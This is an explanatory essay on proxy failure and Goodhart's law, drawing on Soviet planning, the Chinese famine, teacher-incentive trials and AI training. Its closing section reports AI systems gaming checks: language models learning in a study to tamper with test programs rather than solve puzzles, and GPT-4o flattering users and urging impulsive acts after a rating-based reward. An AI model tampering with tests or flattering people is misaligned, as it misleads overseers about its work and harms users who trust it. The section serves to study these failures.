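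John and colleagues suggest that some failures inside companies survive because markets have not yet had time to correct them. This may be true of a new trick, but it also means that a practice isn't necessarily efficient just because companies still use it, though economists have sometimes assumed that it is.

Bankruptcy does not protect people outside the company. If two factories sell the same good at the same price, but only one keeps its pollution filter, the factory with the filter might earn €20 a unit and its rival €30. The rival can expand faster or survive a fall in prices that would close the cleaner factory. Market selection would work against a company with a foolish sales target, but here it would favour the company that does more harm, and stronger competition would speed this up.

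## Evidence from central planning

The Soviet Union had almost no market selection. From the late 1920s, the state set targets for its factories and rescued those that lost money. People who distrust targets often treat the Soviet economy as their clearest case, since it produced enormous amounts of steel while citizens queued for shoes. Economists broadly agree that managers gamed their targets, but disagree about how much of the shortage and waste this explains, because planning had other faults that would have done damage even if every performance measure had been sound.

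### From the plan to the bonus

Gosplan, the state planning committee in Moscow, drew up an annual plan. For every important material, it compared what the economy could supply with what users would need, and adjusted the figures until they roughly balanced. Ministries then divided the totals among their factories, giving each one a set of targets and an allotment of materials. The output target usually mattered most, and planners expressed it in tons, metres or roubles, depending on the product.

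Managers earned a substantial bonus for reaching the target and usually none for falling just short. Suppose a manager gets 300 roubles for fulfilling 100 per cent of the plan and 20 more for each further point. If output is at 99 per cent in the last days of the month, the manager has a strong incentive to pass faulty goods to reach the target, but little incentive to go far beyond it.

The economist Alec Nove gave this difficulty its usual name in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). Success indicators were the figures by which superiors judged managers, and each one favoured some kind of waste. A target in roubles, for instance, counted the cost of materials as part of output. If a workshop put 20 roubles of work into each coat, it could double its recorded output per coat from 50 roubles to 100 by switching from cloth that cost 30 roubles to cloth that cost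 80, without sewing any more coats.

Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. They described managers who hid spare capacity so that planners would set an easy target, and who dropped awkward products in favour of ones that were quick to make. Factories also employed fixers to hunt for supplies. The emigrants had reasons to dwell on the system's faults, but the Soviet press complained of the same practices. Some of this behaviour helped the economy, since a fixer who found a missing part could get a factory working again.

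The same counting misled the leadership. According to a declassified CIA analysis, official growth rates were too high partly because gross output counted some production twice. Factories could also disguise price rises by presenting goods as new, and statisticians recorded this inflation as growth. The state also inflated its own harvest figures in the 1930s, when it began to report the grain standing in the fields instead of the grain in the barns. This fits Goodhart's remark that authorities like to show success.

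### The nail factory

John and colleagues retell the best-known story about Soviet targets, which they call apocryphal. In the story, planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes, and it produces millions of flimsy, unusable ones. When the planners switch to rewarding weight, the factory makes a single gigantic nail.

The giant nail seems to come from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. Some people date the cartoon to 1954 and others to about 1960. In it, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* printed a more believable version about a factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga. The factory made only small nails while planners counted them, and only large ones once planners weighed them. This may have happened, but an anecdote in a foreign magazine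 is weak evidence.

Three closed proxy failures provide better evidence of the same behaviour. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output in tons. Nove later wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick for a similar reason. A factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models of chemical equipment because they were lighter.

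The evidence from central planning doesn't establish the strong version of Goodhart's law for Soviet industry as a whole. Steel output rose from about 4 million tons in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. Some of the steel was too thick, but the Soviet Union wanted tanks and railways, and the extra steel brought it much closer to that goal. Output targets worked best for products that planners could describe in a few words, and worst for clothes and furniture, where people care about fit and variety.

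Scott Alexander blamed competition for many problems in his essay on Moloch. But in *Book Review* (2014), a post about *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, he wrote that gaming "wasn't the crux of the problem" in the Soviet case. The novel had persuaded him that the main problem was allocation, since a perfectly good factory could stand idle because nobody had assigned it one small part.

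### Targets that rise when managers meet them

Planners used each year's output to set the next year's target, so a manager who did very well could expect a harder year to follow. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled how this weakens a bonus. In a simple case, a manager earns *b* roubles for each ton above the target, planners raise the next target by a fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the excess, and the manager discounts future money at a rate *r* a year. An extra ton is then worth:

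*b* × *r* ÷ (*r* + λ)

If *b* is 12 roubles, λ is a half and *r* is 10 per cent, the extra ton is worth only 2 roubles. The manager receives 12 now but loses 6 next year, 3 the year after and so on, and these losses have a present value of 10 roubles. A manager who expected to move to another factory soon would lose less and so work harder.

Better indicators would not have solved this problem, because the manager would hold back even if the measure were perfect. The problem also comes from too little pressure, since the ratchet cancels most of the reward.

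Competition can nearly eliminate the ratchet effect. In the experiments that Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) report in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but very little when there was competition. An employer who responds to good work with tougher demands may lose workers to a rival, and a worker who holds back may lose the job to someone who doesn't.

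Rising targets don't always discourage managers, even without more competition. *The Ratchet Effect*, a 2024 article based on nine annual surveys, confirms that companies raise targets after good results. But managers who had done well saw their next targets as less difficult, and the researchers rejected the ratchet hypothesis for these companies. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Soviet ministries faced rising demands from above, so they would have struggled to make a credible promise not to raise a factory's target.

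### What planners could not know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as which machine is about to fail or which ship is sailing half empty. By the time a report reaches the capital, it may be out of date. Prices pass on some of this knowledge without a report. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and its users use less of it, though most of them never hear about the flood.

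Some of the clearest measurements of this effect come from a market. Robert Jensen studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile phones reached them between 1997 and 2001. Before then, some crews landed their catch at beaches where the buyers had already gone home, while buyers a few miles away ran short. Between 5 and 8 per cent of the catch went to waste. Once crews could phone ahead, the waste almost disappeared, consumer prices fell by 4 per cent and fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent. The fishermen had wanted to sell all their fish even before they had phones, so the study shows that ignorance alone can waste food when nobody is gaming a measure. It can't show how much Soviet planning lost through ignorance.

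Hayek's argument partly fits the account of John and colleagues, who think regulators use proxies because they can't observe everything that matters. But the fish rotted without anyone rewarding a proxy, so planners' lack of knowledge does harm directly, as well as by forcing them to rely on crude measures.

### Shortage without output targets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai traced shortage to what he called the *soft budget constraint*. A firm's budget constraint is soft if the state will cover its losses through subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, and hard if the firm must cover its own costs or close. A manager who expects a rescue has little reason to save materials or turn down an expensive investment, so firms' demand for materials has almost no limit.

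Shortages then lead to worse shortages. A factory that needs 100 tons of steel and expects to receive 80 per cent of what it requests will ask for 125 tons. When every factory does this, planners can meet a smaller share of the requests, so each factory asks for more next time and hoards what it gets.

Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that the government took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to weak ones that a firm's original profit was a poor guide to its profit after these transfers. Hungary is a useful case because in 1968 it abolished compulsory output targets for most firms. Its shops became better stocked than Soviet ones, which suggests that the targets had caused some of the shortages. But Hungarians still waited years for a car or a telephone, and Kornai's explanation covers these remaining shortages.

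### The arithmetic of a full plan

Better computers might seem to solve the planners' problem. In the 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when each product uses up fixed amounts of limited resources. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, works out what it would take to plan a whole economy in this way. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and an allowed error of ε (epsilon), the best guaranteed method he knew of needed a number of steps proportional to:

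(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If the constraints grow in step with the quantities, the work grows roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

Nove had put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a plan for that many products in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place separately. With only a thousand places, the computation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted error. As far as anyone knows, it would be no easier for planners to calculate the right prices and leave factories to buy and sell.

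In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the problem can be solved in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^2.4, which would cut the estimated thousand years to about six months on the same assumptions. Their result is theoretical and doesn't provide a practical program, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the best method known at the time. Shalizi had expected the limit to move. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, he described the difficulty as one of scale rather than principle.

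One critic cited the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who had argued that planning was already feasible. Shalizi answered that Cockshott's 1990 method adds up the resources a plan requires, which is fairly quick, but only after somebody has done the hard part of deciding what to make and how to make it.

More computing power would not solve the planners' other problems. Managers may lie to them about what their factories can do, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for that. The planners also need to know how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and the same for every other pair of goods. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies to a towel, and maximising the number of such bundles, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. A company can plan its own production because it has a simple quantity to maximise, profit, but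 a whole economy has no equivalent.

The computation argument helps to explain why Soviet targets were so crude. Planners who could not handle millions of separate products had to lump them together, and a target for "tons of nails" leaves the manager free to choose the sizes. The argument doesn't directly explain why Soviet shops ran out of shoes, because Gosplan never attempted the kind of full plan the argument is about.

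### If every target had been well chosen

The Soviet economy had output targets both when it grew quickly in the 1950s and when it slowed down. The targets could explain the slowdown only if something else changed, for example if managers got better at gaming them.

In 1995, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education. They could account for the slowdown between 1950 and 1987 without any fall in the rate of technical progress. The Soviet Union kept adding machines, and each addition raised output by less than the one before. Japan and South Korea also invested heavily, but replacing workers with machines seems to have been harder in the Soviet Union. If every lathe needs its own operator, a factory with ten operators gains nothing from an eleventh lathe.

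This account mostly describes the numbers and does not explain why Soviet factories found it so hard to replace workers with machines. Poor incentives to innovate could be part of the reason.

If planners had found a perfect measure of each factory's usefulness, chandeliers would have been lighter, and workshops would have stopped choosing expensive cloth for its own sake. Managers would still have hidden their factories' capacity if good results led to tougher targets. Planners would still not have known which machine was about to break down, and they could not have computed a detailed plan in time. Firms that expected a rescue would still have hoarded steel. The measure would have exposed the hoarding, but that achieves little if the state won't let a firm fail.

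Soviet reforms announced in 1965 replaced gross output with sales and profit as the main targets for factories. This gave factories a reason to make things that customers would accept, but officials still set the prices, so a profitable product was not necessarily a useful one. Growth improved a little in the late 1960s and then slowed again, and ministries gradually went back to giving detailed orders. This is some evidence that the choice of measure was not the main problem, but the reform was too limited to settle the matter.

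### The Great Leap famine

Between 1959 and 1961, a famine in China killed between about 15 million and more than 30 million people, depending on the estimate. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's rapid industrialisation campaign. Officials who had just seen colleagues purged for disloyalty reported enormous harvests. These inflated reports led the state to demand more grain, which left too little in many villages, and people died as a result. Reported grain was a proxy for the real harvest, and it failed under extreme pressure. Researchers have tried to estimate how many deaths came from officials' ambition and how many from the way the state collected grain.

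In 2011 James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower. According to Farley's *Displays of Loyalty* (2011), the politburo, which ranked above the committee, was very hard to enter for anyone who had not taken part in the Long March or the guerrilla struggle before 1949. A full member therefore had little chance of rising further, while an alternate could still hope to become a full member. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternates handed over about 3 per cent more grain on the study's measure of excessive procurement and had an excess death rate 1.11 per thousand higher. They calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

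That figure is too doubtful to rely on. In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review issued an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include wrongly compiled indicators, and Kung and Chen say the original data are no longer available.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) tested the idea in another way, by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. This is a better design because such leaders should be alike in most other respects. The gap in grain procurement between them was about three times the average gap between full and alternate members, as one would expect if people close to promotion try hardest. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very few leaders can have been near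 the line.

In 2015, Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared offered a different explanation, based on rigid quotas. They found that the countryside as a whole had kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly. They also found that more people died in places that produced more grain per head, which was not true in normal years. Rigid quotas explain this pattern, which doesn't obviously follow from officials' ambition.

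Suppose the state expects 300 kilograms of grain per person in a fertile county and 200 in a poor one of the same size. It wants to leave everyone 150, so it sets quotas of 150 and 50. The harvest then falls by a fifth in both, to 240 and 160.

| | Expected harvest | Quota | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile county | 300 | 150 | 240 | 90 |
| Poor county | 200 | 50 | 160 | 110 |

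If a person needs 100 kilograms to survive, people starve in the fertile county even though the two counties together have just enough. Meng, Qian and Yared estimated that this kind of rigidity caused about a third to two-fifths of the famine's deaths.

On these figures, rigid quotas explain roughly twice as many deaths as career incentives do, and the estimate for quotas is better supported. The two shares can't simply be added, because an ambitious official's false report raises the expected harvest, and a rigid quota based on that expectation then leaves people hungry. Planners also had a reason to ignore reports of a bad harvest if they suspected villages of hiding grain. Honest reporting would therefore have saved many lives, but quotas fixed before the harvest could have killed people even if every official had told the truth. Other causes, including the fall in the harvest after the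 state moved farm workers into industry, account for a large share of the deaths.

### One account for planning and for markets

American companies also paid bonuses for output, so proxies alone cannot explain why Soviet shops were emptier than American ones. John and colleagues argue that the two systems differed in what limited failure. Soviet planning lacked the threat of bankruptcy, so a bad proxy could stay in use for decades. Markets have that threat, but it does not protect outsiders from harms such as pollution.

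The Soviet arms industry allows a rough test of this answer, since it worked under the same system of planning. Military inspectors sat in its factories and could refuse faulty goods, and Soviet weapons were generally much better made than Soviet consumer goods. Arms factories also had first claim on good materials and skilled staff, so inspection doesn't explain the whole difference. In 1987 the government put state inspectors into about 1,500 civilian factories. The inspectors rejected so many goods that factories missed their targets and workers lost bonuses, and the authorities soon relaxed the inspections. Inspectors' power to refuse bad goods did little to improve quality if nobody above them would accept lower output.

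The competition account explains the Soviet case less well. Soviet factories had no rivals for their customers, yet they produced shoddy goods year after year. Officials did compete for promotion and ministries for materials, and this may well have mattered in China. But experiments by Charness and colleagues suggest that a Soviet factory would have hidden less of its capacity if it had faced more competition.

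John and colleagues keep a single mechanism, but they explain much of the failure by the strength of the checks on optimisation pressure rather than by the pressure itself. This changes the remedy. Smaller bonuses might have made chandeliers lighter, but customers who could buy elsewhere would also have forced factories to find out which chandeliers people wanted. If researchers judge the strength of the checks only after seeing the results, the account can fit any outcome, as pluralists complain. The arms industry is a fairer test because anyone could see who had the power to refuse goods before judging the quality of those goods.

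## What happens when the pressure is raised or lowered: schools, hospitals and pay

Changing the pressure on a proxy and measuring the goal separately is a better test than collecting famous failures. If the pressure causes the harm, the harm should rise and fall with it. Schools suit this test because researchers can offer bonuses to teachers in randomly chosen schools, then give every pupil a second exam with no rewards attached.

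### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 with below-average results. The prizes went to the schools with the best or most improved averages in the official district exams. They ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a typical month's salary. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50.

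The charity tried to stop schools from raising their scores by keeping weak pupils away from the exam. It counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave anyone who missed a multiple-choice paper 15 marks out of 100. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so a school gained about ten marks for each absentee it persuaded to sit the paper, even if the pupil had learned nothing. Roughly a fifth of pupils had been missing the exams, for which families had to pay about $2.

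The charity also set its own exam, whose results did not affect the prizes. The table shows how far the prize schools were ahead of the others. All rows except the second are in standard deviations (SD).

| | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Pupils sitting the official exam | +6.4 points | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
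| Marks of those who sat it | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Marks on the charity's exam | +0.05 | −0.02 | Too few schools |

About two-thirds of the second-year gain on the formula came from more pupils sitting the exam. The prizes did not reduce the number who dropped out. Teachers were still absent about as often as teachers elsewhere and set no more homework, although 75 per cent of those interviewed said they had set more. Exam practice outside normal lessons did increase. Pupils also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer, probably in part because teachers told them not to leave blanks.

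This is proxy failure in John and colleagues' sense, because the rewarded score rose much more than any other measure. But none of the broader measures got worse, so the trial does not support the strong version of Goodhart's law. Even the divergence is less certain than it looks in the table. The margin of error on the charity's exam in the second year runs from about −0.14 to +0.11 SD, and the gap between the two exams is not statistically significant. The charity also switched its exam that year from multiple choice to mostly written answers. The loss of the gain is consistent with pupils having learned exam technique, but the switch makes the two years hard to compare.

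### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial began in 2005 in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, assigned 300 village primary schools at random to three equal groups. In one group, each teacher's bonus depended on the progress of that teacher's own pupils. In another, all the teachers in a school shared the same result. The third group had no bonuses. In the first year the formula was:

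bonus = 500 rupees × (gain in average score, in percentage points − 5)

A gain of 12 points therefore earned 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. A gain of 5 points or less earned nothing, and only maths and language scores counted.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 SD in maths and 0.17 SD in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 SD in science and 0.18 SD in social studies, although teachers earned no bonuses for those subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman traced these extra gains to the progress in maths and especially in language. Once they allowed for that progress, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science and social studies scores. A child who reads better may also learn more from a social studies textbook.

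The gains don't seem to come from drilling either. They were about as large on new questions as on ones that teachers could have seen before, and about as large on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. The gain was significantly bigger on multiple-choice questions in only one of six comparisons.

The trial also compared different strengths of pressure. Suppose a school has three teachers with classes of equal size, and one teacher's class improves by three points more than it otherwise would. Above the 5-point threshold, the individual bonus pays that teacher an extra 1,500 rupees. The shared bonus pays the teacher only 500 more, because the school's average rises by just one point. The individual bonus is thus about three times as strong an incentive. After two years it had raised scores in the rewarded subjects by 0.28 SD, compared with 0.15 SD for the shared bonus.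 The difference is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but it tentatively suggests that more pressure produced more improvement.

Measurement without rewards did not raise scores. The schools without bonuses still had tests, inspections and reports on their results, but their pupils scored no better than pupils in schools that had none of these. Extra teachers and materials cost more than the bonuses but had a smaller effect, raising scores by 0.09 standard deviations over the two years.

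### Why the two trials came out differently

Economists who study jobs with several tasks expect bonuses to help when workers have time to spare and when the easiest way to raise the measure is close to doing the job well. Muralidharan and Sundararaman thought both conditions probably held in India. An earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. But Kenyan teachers were away about a fifth of the time, so spare time can't explain the difference between the two countries by itself. Attendance did not improve in either country, but the Indian teachers seem to have taught more, and better, on the days they came.

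The rewards also differed. An Indian teacher above the threshold earned more for every further point, while a Kenyan school far from winning a prize gained nothing from a small improvement. The Indian organisers sent five outside examiners to each school, marked the papers centrally and used mostly new questions. They treated a missing child as having made no progress, which gave teachers much less reason to raise attendance than the Kenyan rule did. The bonuses had no significant effect on how many Indian children missed the tests.

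Any of these differences might explain why the results differ, and we cannot tell which from two trials in different countries. The results may also conflict less than they seem, because the top of the Kenyan margin of error is about the same as the Indian gain in science. Still, the Kenyan charity's exam tested English and maths in a new format, and the closest Indian equivalent is the set of unfamiliar questions, where pupils did improve.

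Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect of performance pay on learning. Across these four experiments, rewarding test scores produced broad gains once, narrow gains once and no gains twice. None found that pupils learned less than they would have without the reward.

### Cheating in Chicago

Evidence of harm is easier to find where the stakes are higher. Chicago made pupils with low scores repeat a year and put weak schools on probation. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for classes with both unexpected jumps or drops in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. For instance, if a dozen children all get six hard questions in a row right after failing easier ones, an adult may have filled in the answers.

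Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary classrooms each year. NBER's summary of their work, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, puts the figure at 3 to 5 per cent. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as the proxy account predicts.

This shows that pressure leads people to take shortcuts, but not that children learned less as a result. Altering an answer sheet takes a few minutes after the lesson is over, so it doesn't reduce teaching time. It more likely harms pupils whose false scores hide that they need help. The estimate is a minimum because careful cheats leave fewer traces.

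Other American research without random assignment describes subtler responses. According to Glewwe and colleagues, an incentive programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had a much smaller effect on a test that carried no reward. School districts in Virginia put more calories into school lunches on the days of important tests.

### Two kinds of pressure in Texas

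A pupil could improve on a second exam as well as the first without being any better off. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) reports how pupils fared as adults. From the mid-1990s, Texas rated its high schools by the share of tenth-graders who passed tests in maths, reading and writing. A school rated "Low-Performing" could face layoffs or closure, while a school higher up the scale could be rated "Recognized". The system later became a blueprint for federal law (*When Does Accountability Work?*, Education Next).

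The state raised the pass rate a school needed to avoid the lowest rating by five percentage points a year, from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000. A school where 38 per cent of pupils were likely to pass was therefore safe in 1995 but at risk in 1998, when the minimum reached 40 per cent. This allowed Deming and colleagues to compare year groups in the same school that were under different amounts of pressure.

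Pupils in schools that risked the lowest rating did better in the maths test, took more advanced maths and were more likely to finish high school on time and complete a four-year degree. At 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had started with low scores. In schools close to the "Recognized" rating, the pressure did not raise test scores, and low-scoring pupils took less maths, got less education and earned less as adults. Deming and colleagues found strong signs that these schools had classified such pupils as having special educational needs, which exempted them from the tests that counted towards the rating.

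So the same tests, in the same state and years, did good under one threshold and harm under the other. Low-scoring pupils near the higher threshold ended up worse off than similar pupils under less pressure, which is close to the strong version of Goodhart's law. The study can't show whether the rating system as a whole was worth having, because its comparison can't detect effects that were the same for every school.

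One reason for the contrast may be that schools with high pass rates have much more to gain from exempting pupils who would fail. If 25 of a school's 100 pupils pass, getting one more through raises the pass rate by a full point, to 26 per cent. Exempting a pupil who would fail raises it only to 25 out of 99, or 25.3 per cent. If 80 of the 100 pupils pass, one more success still adds a full point, but an exemption raises the rate to 80.8 per cent. An exemption is therefore worth about a quarter as much as a success in the first school and about four-fifths as much in the second.

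The same would apply to a hospital that has to treat a certain share of its patients on time. If half are treated on time, striking one late patient from the records raises that share half as much as treating one more patient on time. At 95 per cent, the two are almost equally useful, and striking out the patient is less work. One would therefore expect more false records near a very high target than near a modest one, though this is only a prediction. Testing it would require a measure that the hospital does not compile itself, such as an outside count of arrivals or of later deaths.

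### When the pressure falls

In the year after the Kenyan trial's last prizes, pupils in the prize schools were no more likely than others to sit the official exam, and the schools' lead on the prize formula almost disappeared. This confirms that the prizes had caused the rise in exam attendance. Nothing improved when the pressure fell, but the prizes had done no measurable harm that ending them could undo.

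The remaining lead in marks, 0.08 SD, is too uncertain to show whether pupils kept what they had learned. Fading alone does not prove that gains were false, because the effects of almost all educational programmes seem to fade when the programmes end, as Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out. But Glewwe and colleagues note that gains from some other programmes in the same part of Kenya lasted.

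The Texas results imply that relaxing the pressure would have had opposite effects in different schools. It would have left weak pupils with somewhat less education and income in schools at risk of the lowest rating, but spared weak pupils harm in schools aiming for the higher one. On social media, switching off ranked feeds had no measurable effect on polarisation in most experiments. If optimisation pressure were the common root, lowering it should bring widespread benefits, but these results are much more mixed.

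### Where targets helped

Targets did the most good in the Indian schools and in the Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating. In both places, many pupils lacked basic skills and the target rewarded progress in those skills. Real improvement was also a practical way to raise the score. In India, pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 SD, so teachers had not concentrated on a few children near a pass mark. They had no reason to, because the formula used the average of the whole class.

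The Indian organisers chose these safeguards before they knew the results, which answers the objection that one can always find a constraint afterwards to fit the account by John and colleagues. But the Kenyan charity also planned its safeguards in advance. It excluded pupils who joined after the programme began, to stop schools from recruiting good ones, and limited the prizes to teachers who were already there. Its penalty for missing the exam was meant to keep children in school, but avoiding that penalty became the easiest way to gain extra marks.

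A stronger test would vary one safeguard at a time, for example by giving half the schools in a trial outside examiners and letting the rest supervise their own exams. Until someone does that, our account of what makes a good target is a reasonable guess based on a handful of studies.

### Whether remedies carry over between fields

If these failures have a common root, a remedy that works in one field should work in others. Sohl-Dickstein took his remedies from machine learning, where several of them reliably prevent overfitting, and suggested a social version of each. He offered these as ideas to explore and did not test them.

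One proposed remedy is friction, which means making every action slightly more costly. There could be a small charge for each email, and court fees could rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. If one lawsuit cost €10, ten would cost €1,000. In a statistical model, a general penalty of this kind works even if nobody knows in advance what the model would get wrong. In institutions, friction also discourages useful behaviour. The $2 fee for the Kenyan exams, for example, kept poor children from taking them. The trials that tried to prevent gaming instead relied on rules against particular shortcuts, which somebody has to guess in advance.

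Limits on capacity have a similar drawback. A very small statistical model cannot overfit much, and Sohl-Dickstein proposed limiting campaign spending and the size of lobbying groups for the same reason. In Kenya, teachers got better at raising their results under the prize formula once they understood it. But in India, the bonus had a larger effect on pupils whose teachers had more training. Less capable teachers there would have produced less learning and probably no less gaming.

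Sohl-Dickstein also suggested adding randomness. A popular university would still rank its applicants, but would then admit them by a lottery in which each applicant's chance is proportional to:

1 ÷ (number of top candidates + applicant's rank)

With ten top candidates and ten places, the applicant ranked tenth has odds proportional to 1/20 and the one ranked eleventh to 1/21, so moving up one place improves the odds by 5 per cent. Under the usual system, the same move would turn certain rejection into certain admission, which gives applicants a strong reason to spend months polishing an application. Research funders could use the same method for grants. A fair trial would have to show that applicants wasted less effort and that the winners' later work was no worse.

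This lottery lowers the stakes, and the trials show that lower stakes are not always better. If applicants raised their rank mainly by learning more, the lottery would weaken their reason to learn. But noise helps in machine learning because it stops a model from memorising accidental details of its examples. Unpredictable exam questions are more like that kind of noise than the lottery is. Texas published its questions after each test and changed the content very little, while more than four-fifths of the questions in each Indian test were new.

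Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, recommend using many different proxies that change over time. They point out that a hungry animal also has circuits that make it drink and mate, and that it does best when no single drive takes over. They also cite experiments in which too much communication made groups of people less diverse and worse at their tasks. Groups did better when members worked alone first and then combined their answers. These experiments tested group problem-solving, and nobody in them was gaming a reward, so they support the remedy only indirectly.

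Varying the measure could help the imaginary teacher who earned one point for an hour of lessons and three for an hour of drilling. If the school picks one of four exam formats at random, and each needs its own kind of drilling, an hour of drilling for one format earns three points only a quarter of the time. That averages 0.75 points, so ordinary lessons become the better choice. But variety protects a goal only if the measures have different weaknesses. Texas judged its schools by up to fifteen pass rates, covering three subjects for the whole year group and for four groups within it, but exempting a pupil removed them from every rate in which they would have counted.

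*Early stopping* carries over best. Engineers keep some data out of a model's training, test the model on it during training, and stop when those results start to worsen. An exam with no reward attached can be used to check a bonus scheme in the same way. In India, the lead in science held steady from the first year to the second and the lead in social studies grew, so the bonuses would have continued under this rule. In Kenya, the rewarded marks rose in the second year while the lead on the charity's exam disappeared, which would have been a reason to stop after one year. However, the Kenyan change could easily have been due to chance, and a school has far fewer results to go on than an engineer does.

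The check also has to stay free of rewards, or teachers will start preparing for it too, and its results have to arrive early enough to act on. In Texas, the harm showed up in an unrewarded measure, pupils' earnings at age 25, but by then the schools had been trying to earn the higher rating for years.

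## Evidence from AI systems and engineering accidents

AI training provides the clearest case for the claim that optimisation pressure makes proxies fail, although many AI failures have other causes as well. Researchers can choose the reward, decide how strongly to optimise for it and sometimes check every answer against the goal. In schools, researchers have to estimate what teachers would have done without a bonus. The claim is harder to test on engineering accidents, because investigators have to reconstruct each one afterwards.

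### How training rewards a shortcut

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to write answers that score well. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem and gets one point for each attempt that passes a set of tests. One attempt solves the problem, one passes by tampering with the tests, and two fail. The average score is half a point. A common algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored above average, so it reinforces the honest solution and the tampering equally. If honest attempts succeed a quarter of the time and tampering always works, tampering scores four times as many points per attempt, and over thousands of problems the model will probably come to tamper more often. Once every attempt passes by tampering, all the scores are equal and the algorithm can learn nothing more from them.

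Whether a model discovers the shortcut depends on more than the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded them when a test program accepted the answer. The models could also edit the puzzle or the test program. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use the results in training, so they could measure both the proxy and the goal exactly. Two of the eight models learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

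They then repeated the experiment with the models that had not learned to cheat, first training them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept only examples that passed the test program, but about 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. This was enough for several of the models to learn to cheat. Two ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time, and some abandoned correct solutions in favour of cheating, which comes close to the strong version of Goodhart's law. One model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, still hardly ever cheated.

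The reward and the loophole were the same for all the models, so they can't explain why only some cheated. The difference came from what the models had learned earlier, which optimisation pressure then amplified. However, the models were small and the puzzle was simple, and a more capable model might find the shortcut without any examples.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

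OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

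This fits the proxy account well, because good advice and flattery can both get a thumbs-up. It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no figures for flattery before and after the update.

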